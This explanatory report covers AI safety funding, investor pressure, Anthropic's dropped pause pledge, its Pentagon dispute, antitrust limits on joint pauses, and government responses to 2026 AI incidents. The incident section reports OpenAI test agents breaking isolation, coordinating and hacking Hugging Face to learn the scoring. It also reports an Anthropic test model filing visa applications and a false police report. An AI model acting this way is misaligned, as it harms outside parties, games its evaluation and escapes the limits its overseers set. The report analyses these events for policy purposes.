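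Expertise is harder to replace than money. According to the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient has 70 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, and the OpenAI Foundation has two. Expected 2026 grants come to about $14 million per staff member at Coefficient and $125 million at the foundation. If Coefficient left, other donors might have enough money to fill part of the gap but too few people to judge where it should go.

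A single funder can also directly help coordination by giving a field common tools. Coefficient supported Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, a test of knowledge useful in biology laboratories. Developers now use both in their pre-release evaluations. Institutes that run the same test can compare their results more easily than institutes whose donors each paid for a different one.

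But funders that follow the same strategy also make the same mistakes. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in that area. Coefficient says it can usually point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grants. Its estimate is not independent, because it advises such donors and wants more of them, but it is also arguing against its own dominance.

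Many grantees want to get only a minority of their budgets from Good Ventures or any other single source. This protects them if that source leaves, but it can also magnify cuts by other donors. Suppose a group receives $5 million from Good Ventures and $5 million from others, and accepts no more than half its money from Good Ventures. If the others cut their support by $2 million, the group can accept only $3 million from Good Ventures, so its budget falls from $10 million to $6 million.

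Relying on a few donors is most harmful in policy work, where the source of a grant also affects whom an organisation can persuade. Coefficient notes that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. It adds that some conservative groups may be a poor fit for Good Ventures even when their work could be influential. That was a serious gap in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress and were deciding the future of CAISI and the state AI laws.

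## How investors' money affects safety commitments among companies

Investors help pay for the safety teams inside AI companies, while donors fund much of the safety research outside them. Investment can weaken or strengthen a company's safety commitments. It buys the computing power that speeds up development, and investors who pay a high price for shares expect sales to keep growing, so a company that pauses alone has more to lose. But a company with plenty of cash can hire safety researchers, turn down a customer or hold back a product without going bankrupt.

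Anthropic illustrates both effects. Investors put about $107 billion into the company around its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, and it had about $200 billion in the bank, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy—Itself*. But the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Other estimates reach $900 billion because they count more contracts over a longer period. If Anthropic paid the $450 billion evenly over seven years, its cash would cover about three years of payments with no sales. In practice the cash would run out sooner, because Anthropic also has to pay salaries and some of the largest bills come early, but it could still afford to stop training for a few months.

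A pause in releasing models would cost Anthropic sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. After six months without a release, Anthropic would be selling only models of an age that now brings in less than 20% of its revenue. In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before listing, Anthropic warned that rivals with fewer safeguards might improve their models faster than it does.

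### How OpenAI's board lost control in November 2023

When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it left a nonprofit board in charge and told investors to treat their money as something like a donation. Microsoft later committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to accept unless the board resigned. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors, which valued the company at about $86 billion. By 22 November the board had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

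The investors had no votes, but they could offer the staff jobs elsewhere and a buyer for their shares. This made the board's legal power almost useless, since it would have been left running a company with hardly any employees. Money was probably not the staff's only motive, as many were loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself.

It is less clear that investors overturned a decision about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety may therefore have contributed to the distrust, but the board never ordered a pause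 for investors to reverse.

The crisis also made one of OpenAI's promises to its rivals less believable. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping that promise would hurt investors and staff far more than losing a chief executive did, and a board that could not dismiss Altman would be unlikely to enforce it.

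Anthropic's founders have more protection from outside shareholders. They jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, according to an NPR story republished as HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. As at OpenAI, the people best placed to overrule a cautious board may work for the company. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so they would lose a great deal if a delay hurt the share price.

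### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A company safety policy is a developer's published account of the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

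| | Earlier policy | Policy from 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would pause | When it lacked the safeguards that its policy required | Only if it also had a significant lead over competitors |
| Effect of a less careful competitor | In later versions, Anthropic could lower the safeguards it required | A competitor close behind is enough to remove the expectation of a pause |
| Main public documents | The policy and reports on particular models | Regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work |

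Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that governments had acted slowly, that tests for dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

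Anthropic's earlier pledge had already become weaker than it sounded. Mengesha points out that the company had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without them. He also argues that companies resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' freedom and give away their bargaining position. A vague condition such as a "significant lead" leaves managers more freedom.

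The new condition is weakest when companies' models are about equally good, which is when coordination matters most. Neither of two such companies has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both follow the condition and think their next model is dangerous. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, so the condition may rarely apply.

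Anthropic's defenders can reply that a modest promise it will keep is more useful to others than a strong one it would break. California's SB 53 strengthens this argument. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so breaking a pledge to pause could now have legal consequences. But the law also makes Anthropic's rewrite of its plan more significant, because a company that weakens its plan reduces what California can enforce.

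Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation less than two weeks before the new policy took effect. Investors' expectations plausibly influenced the decision, but the company cited competition. The two explanations overlap because investors were also funding competitors' efforts to move quickly.

### What happened when the Pentagon used contracts as a lever

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control.

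Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March.

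The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic, since even the full $200 million would have equalled only about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat because, as Hegseth first described it, it would have forced every military contractor, supplier and partner to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Those include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic depends on for computing power.

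Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the broader designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noticed that the government had contradicted itself. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

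On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", whatever their motives.

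The exclusion was still in force in late November. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but contractors have to stop only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to hear the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The same day, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

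Revenue from commercial customers probably helped Anthropic keep its limits. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), but the number of customers spending at least six figures a year with it still grew twelvefold in a year. A company that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue would have found it much harder to refuse.

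Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Trump's order. OpenAI said the agreement protected similar principles, but it accepted the language on lawful use that Anthropic had rejected. A company can keep its own models out of a use it considers dangerous, but it can prevent that use only if its competitors also refuse.

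The appeals court's reasoning could make this harder. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Anthropic's training Claude to refuse some tasks. Every major developer trains its models to refuse something. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling could therefore extend to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority would answer that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that a buyer may reject a product that doesn't do what the buyer needs. Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

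### Pauses and pledges while the money was still coming in

Some AI companies and their staff showed restraint despite competition and high valuations. In July 2026, AI company staff signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training after their models broke into outside systems. The industry was growing very fast at the time. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, more than 12 times what it was a year earlier.

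*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare the company's latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) says it halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Shelving a product is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because the company gives up expected sales.

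Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It proposed that companies admit outside evaluators to work inside them, coordinate how fast they develop AI, and seek cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

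| Move in 2026 | What it committed a company to | Who could end or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nothing, unless management acted on it | Management |
| OpenAI's pause, August | Two weeks without some training of its latest models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Several weeks without its riskier training environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Stopping most work on its most capable models until it trusts its new safeguards | OpenAI |
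| Joint pacing, September | Nothing until competitors also agree | Any major competitor |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Continuing outside access to internal work | The company, within the terms of any contract it signs |

A staff letter can matter if the signatories have something to bargain with. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 because almost all of them signed a letter threatening to quit, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Staff who want a slowdown have a weaker threat, because a company that loses its most cautious employees may go faster.

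The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, which may have made each less costly, but there is no public evidence that the companies agreed on them. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The pauses were partial, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop all its training for months while a competitor carried on.

At the listing in November, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. This sounds close to the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally and will do the rest of what Amodei proposed only if the whole industry does. The two statements can be reconciled because Amodei did not say how confident the company must be or who decides.

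METR's embedded evaluators found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Outsiders could not easily have learned this. Amodei told CNBC that his company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing to drive at 90, so he might say that development would have sped up even more without that restraint. METR's finding can't settle that, but it shows that any restraint had not stopped development from accelerating. OpenAI's agreement with its four evaluators in November could make the two companies easier to compare.

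This access should make it harder for companies to hide progress from each other, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. It does less to reduce the temptation to break promises, since an evaluator who sees a company breaking one may have no power to stop it. Listing on the stock market adds another check, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important. But American courts often dismiss such cases when the promise used vague wording, such as "as long as is necessary."

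Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should ask whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced this test as a public company. It held back a new model earlier in 2026 at the risk of losing sales, but it did not then have to explain a bad quarter to stock market investors.

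### Whether competition law permits joint restraint

The part of Amodei's proposal that would do most to slow the race is also the hardest to carry out legally. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn plain agreements between competitors to produce less, without asking whether they had good effects. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that this was such an agreement.

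Companies that agree to a delay might not be able to defend it under antitrust law by saying it was for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself. Companies planning a pause could try to distinguish their case by showing that a joint safety standard would improve their product, but no court has ruled on an AI pause.

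European law also covers agreements to restrain technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. An AI pause would be easier to defend, since the carmakers were holding back technology that would have protected the public. The EU can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers if the restriction is necessary and leaves enough competition. But the companies would have to show that they met these conditions, and regulators could disagree years later.

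*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) considers several ways to organise a pause. If a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop certain work and other developers would be told to stop related work. The companies might do this voluntarily, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor or follow a legal requirement. Competition law is an obstacle to the first two or three, depending on how the companies arrange them. A shared auditor does not remove the problem, because courts can treat companies that coordinate through a common partner as if they had agreed directly. METR can work in several companies and publish its findings, but passing one company's release plans to another would be riskier.

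The companies have safer options. Each can decide independently to pause, even if it expects others to follow. They can share information about security flaws. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying as political activity. The Defense Production Act also allows officials to approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against competition claims. A joint slowdown may therefore depend on support from the administration that tried to punish Anthropic for its limits on military use.

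### What a fall in investment might do

No leading AI developer has gone through a long fall in investment since it began making safety commitments, so what would happen to those commitments in one is conjecture. Such a fall is possible. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion before it listed, as its growth slowed and prices for AI services dropped. Its shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, and by the next morning they had briefly traded at about $83.46, a fall of 25%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A few days of trading are weak evidence of a company's long-term prospects, but they show how quickly the value of investors' shares can shrink.

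Much safety work depends on investors' money. AI companies pay their own safety researchers and give them computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. Donations from AI company founders and staff depend on the value of their shares, and some of the funding for outside evaluators may too. A market crash could therefore weaken companies' safety teams and the outsiders who check their work at the same time.

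A fall in investment might also ease the race by making it harder to pay for the next generation of models. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the ease of pacing depends on the speed of safety research relative to the fastest possible speed of development. Suppose safety research starts at half that speed. If a crash slows development by 40% and safety research by 20%, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and pacing becomes easier. If safety research slows by 60% instead, the ratio falls to 0.33 and pacing becomes harder.

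Anthropic's contracts make the worse outcome more likely. It has to pay for most of its computing power whether or not it uses it, so cutting back on training would save relatively little in the short term. It can cut other spending much faster, but cutting safety salaries would also save relatively little. If a company employed 500 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, dismissing all of them would save $500 million a year, less than 1% of the average annual bill for $450 billion in computing commitments over seven years. The company would have more reason to take away the researchers' computing power, which it could use to build or sell products.

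Evidence from other industries also suggests that financial trouble harms safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that workers suffered more injuries at companies with more debt or less cash. Companies already knew how to reduce the dangers in these studies. AI safety research may be even easier to postpone, since its benefits are less certain.

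Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team during its layoffs in early 2023, but it kept a separate office for responsible AI and was investing heavily in OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's experience suggests that a boom can harm safety commitments just as much as a downturn. In July 2023 it promised a new team working on how to control future AI systems a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, while its revenue was growing quickly. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

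A downturn would also hurt some companies more than others. Google could keep paying for AI from its advertising revenue, but Anthropic has almost no business besides AI. If weaker developers closed or merged, fewer companies would have to agree on a pause. But a company close to failure might first release a model too early because it needed the sales, and stronger competitors would then have to decide whether to follow.

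## When AI incidents push governments toward coordination

An accident can win political support for AI safety that years of warnings did not. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Within three months the US government had signed an accord with six AI companies, agreed to hold talks with China and told developers to report security incidents. Many of these ideas were older than the break-in, so it may not have caused all of this, and none of them became law.

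### How a crisis creates an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington about how subjects reach the top of the government's agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that policy tends to change when three things coincide: officials see a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. He called this opening a "policy window". A crisis makes the problem obvious and may change the mood, but it rarely leaves time to write a good proposal, so people who already have one gain an advantage. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, or when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done very little.

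Thomas Birkland defined "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects depended partly on which groups were organised to use them. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. After arguing about liability for oil spills for some 14 years, Congress passed a law within 17 months of the accident. Opponents of change also organise, and often describe the event as an isolated mistake.

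The theory predicts that attention will fade and that governments will mostly adopt existing proposals. The second prediction is almost too easy to confirm, because someone has usually already suggested any given policy. A better test is which of the available proposals a government chose, and whether anything lasted after the public lost interest.

### The argument that AI needs a crisis

In March 2026, four months before the break-in, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues applied this theory to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that binding international rules for the most advanced AI are close to impossible under present conditions.

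They give several reasons. The United States has little incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Middle powers want investment and access to technology, and fear losing both if they regulate strictly. Governments also have far less money for AI regulation than the companies have to invest. The EU set aside about €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Finally, countries disagree about basic facts, including what AI systems can do.

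Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They want governments to prepare for a crisis by drafting agreements in advance, deciding which risks are unacceptable, and giving testing institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also recommend private communication channels between rival governments.

The deadlock the paper describes is real but narrower than it may sound. The EU's AI Act already binds developers across 27 countries, and no AI disaster preceded it. One of the paper's own examples also suggests that a crisis isn't always necessary. In 2016, countries adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. A draft had been ready for years, and countries adopted it because their interests had gradually aligned,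 not because of a sudden disaster.

### What three earlier crises left behind

The paper examines the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. The table adds earlier and later events that affect how well these cases support the paper's argument.

| Crisis | What already existed | What followed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Central banks, the G20, the Basel Committee on bank rules and the Financial Stability Forum | Bailouts, stricter bank rules and a Financial Stability Board to replace the Forum | Most of the new rules and bodies, though Congress loosened American rules in 2018 |
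| WannaCry, 2017 | National cyber agencies, a software fix and UN norms from 2015 | Central coordination of British responses to cyberattacks | The British changes, with little new international governance |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | The WHO and binding health regulations | Mostly separate national responses | Revised regulations in 2024 and a treaty in 2025, with key parts unfinished |

The financial crisis is the strongest case of a crisis pushing governments to coordinate. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the damage was spreading, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise that governments mostly strengthened institutions they already had. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

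Even this change was partly reversed. In 2018, a decade after the crisis, Congress raised the asset threshold at which the strictest federal supervision automatically applied to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023, though tighter supervision might not have saved it.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its planning for such attacks.

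According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the WannaCry attack also helped establish that hospitals and other critical infrastructure should be off limits to state hackers. But a UN expert group had already agreed on a norm against attacking critical infrastructure in 2015. In June 2017, a month after the attack, the next UN expert group failed to agree on a report, and governments did not use any opportunity the attack had created to set international rules.

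The pandemic is a warning against relying too much on existing institutions. The WHO was more than 70 years old, and its members had legally binding rules for reporting outbreaks. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the poor response on the WHO's lack of enforcement powers, disputes about the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, and competition for vaccines. The lack of enforcement powers is a doubtful explanation, because the Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its standards either and relies on members to put them into national law.

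They also conclude that the pandemic produced few or no lasting international arrangements. That is slightly harsh, because WHO members have since added a higher level of alert to their regulations and adopted a pandemic treaty, but the treaty took five years and is not yet complete.

Three cases cannot show which conditions matter most. The financial crisis met all four conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues consider important: similar harm to the main powers, existing institutions, agreement on the facts, and concentrated authority. The pandemic met few of them, so any of the four might explain the difference. The paper also covers only very large events, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller.

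### The incidents of July to October 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

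An Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them, and its systems remained secure. Anthropic also disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. These incidents did little damage, but voters could understand them more easily than an attack on a company most of them had never heard of.

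The October emergency was different because no AI system had escaped anyone's control. AFP's *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) explains that the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites by one estimate. OpenAI had paid for the search. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaws independently a few weeks later. Both firms reported them privately so that PHP's developers could prepare a fix, but details leaked on 20 October, a day before the fix was due to be released.

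On 21 October, governments took websites offline before attackers could exploit the flaws. The Netherlands shut down its national digital identity service, and France made local government sites inaccessible, including one for the Paris police. NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered* (2026) reports that Finland and Germany also reported disruptions and that some companies had already seen early signs of attacks. Australia's cyber agency said it knew of no active exploitation, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

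The PHP emergency fits the Chatham House conditions better than the Hugging Face break-in. It threatened many countries at once, governments trusted the technical experts, and cyber agencies already had procedures for such an event. The agencies acted within hours but mostly followed their own national procedures, so the case is better evidence that preparation helps than that a crisis creates new cooperation.

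The incident could also be used to argue for or against controlling AI. Advocates of stricter rules can point out that a model found flaws people had missed for more than a decade, and that criminals could do the same. Developers can reply that AI found the flaws for defenders first. Birkland's work suggests that the groups best able to spread their interpretation will have the most influence over what governments do next.

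### What Washington announced

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside evaluator should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee both.

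The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a large say in what counts as compliance. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter notes that regulators or private parties could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it broke its commitments, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had seriously misled investors. Business customers could also write the four layers into contracts. Enforcement in each case depends on someone discovering the breach.

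Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the period began on 4 October, its advice is due on 1 February 2027. Congress did not create the Force, and a later president could dissolve it.

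On 9 October the Force said that developers had to report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Its statement, quoted by RMF24, called reporting incidents and repairing the damage "not optional". The Force also demanded cooperation with law enforcement and warned that the government would not tolerate delays. But it named no penalty, and under its reported charter it is supposed to study whether the law should require such reports.

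The talks with China began to take shape slightly earlier. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the Americans preferred "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November.

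| Response | Binding? | New public money? | State of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel and dialogue, 25 September | No, a political understanding | None announced | Both governments announced it and planned further talks by November |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No, though false claims may bring legal trouble | None, since companies pay | OpenAI has agreed to outside evaluation, but the government has not explained how it will monitor companies |
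| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | No, it advises the president | None announced | It is working, with recommendations due in early 2027 |
| Incident-reporting requirement, 9 October | The Force says so, but names no law or penalty | None announced | The Force has demanded action from Anthropic and is still designing a reporting process |

An incident channel could be valuable even without funding or legal force. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, a quick warning might keep the victim's government from mistaking the attack for a deliberate act of war. But both sides must be willing to answer, and they may refuse when relations are bad, which is when they would most need the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

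### Which responses did the incidents cause?

There is good evidence that the incidents led to the reporting requirement. Clayton mentioned Anthropic's visa applications when explaining why the Force was considering a mandatory system, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said his group had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and repair their systems.

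California already required large developers to report serious incidents, and President Biden's revoked order had required reports on models and safety tests. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill covers attempts by a model to resist shutdown, theft of a model, and signs that a model could help attack critical infrastructure. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

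Another bill, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would also require incident reports, along with plans for responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. He thought it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had needed an export law to delay the models. So Lieu saw the gap in the government's powers as a reason to act even without an accident.

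The incidents probably influenced the accord as well, but the evidence is less direct. The Associated Press says that Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The accord's language about unintended hacking also fits the summer's events. But other pressures may have contributed. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had recently resigned with a public warning, Dario Amodei had called for slower development, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, Mark Zuckerberg gives a more general reason, that the companies wanted customers and the public to trust the technology.

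Outside audits had also been proposed before July. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules included them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June comment on the blueprint, counted them among the most important requirements. The comment warned that the blueprint looked like a list of obligations but left out the steps needed first. The accord has a similar weakness, because it promises audits before anyone has settled how to conduct them.

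The case that the Force was a response to the incidents is weaker still. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Clayton's later comments show that the incidents affected the Force's work, but not that they prompted its creation.

The US–China dialogue also had a predecessor in the two countries' first government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The incidents may have made a channel for emergencies seem more urgent, but the two governments had already been discussing AI risks for more than two years. The PHP shutdowns cannot have caused any of the four American responses, because the shutdowns came after all of them.

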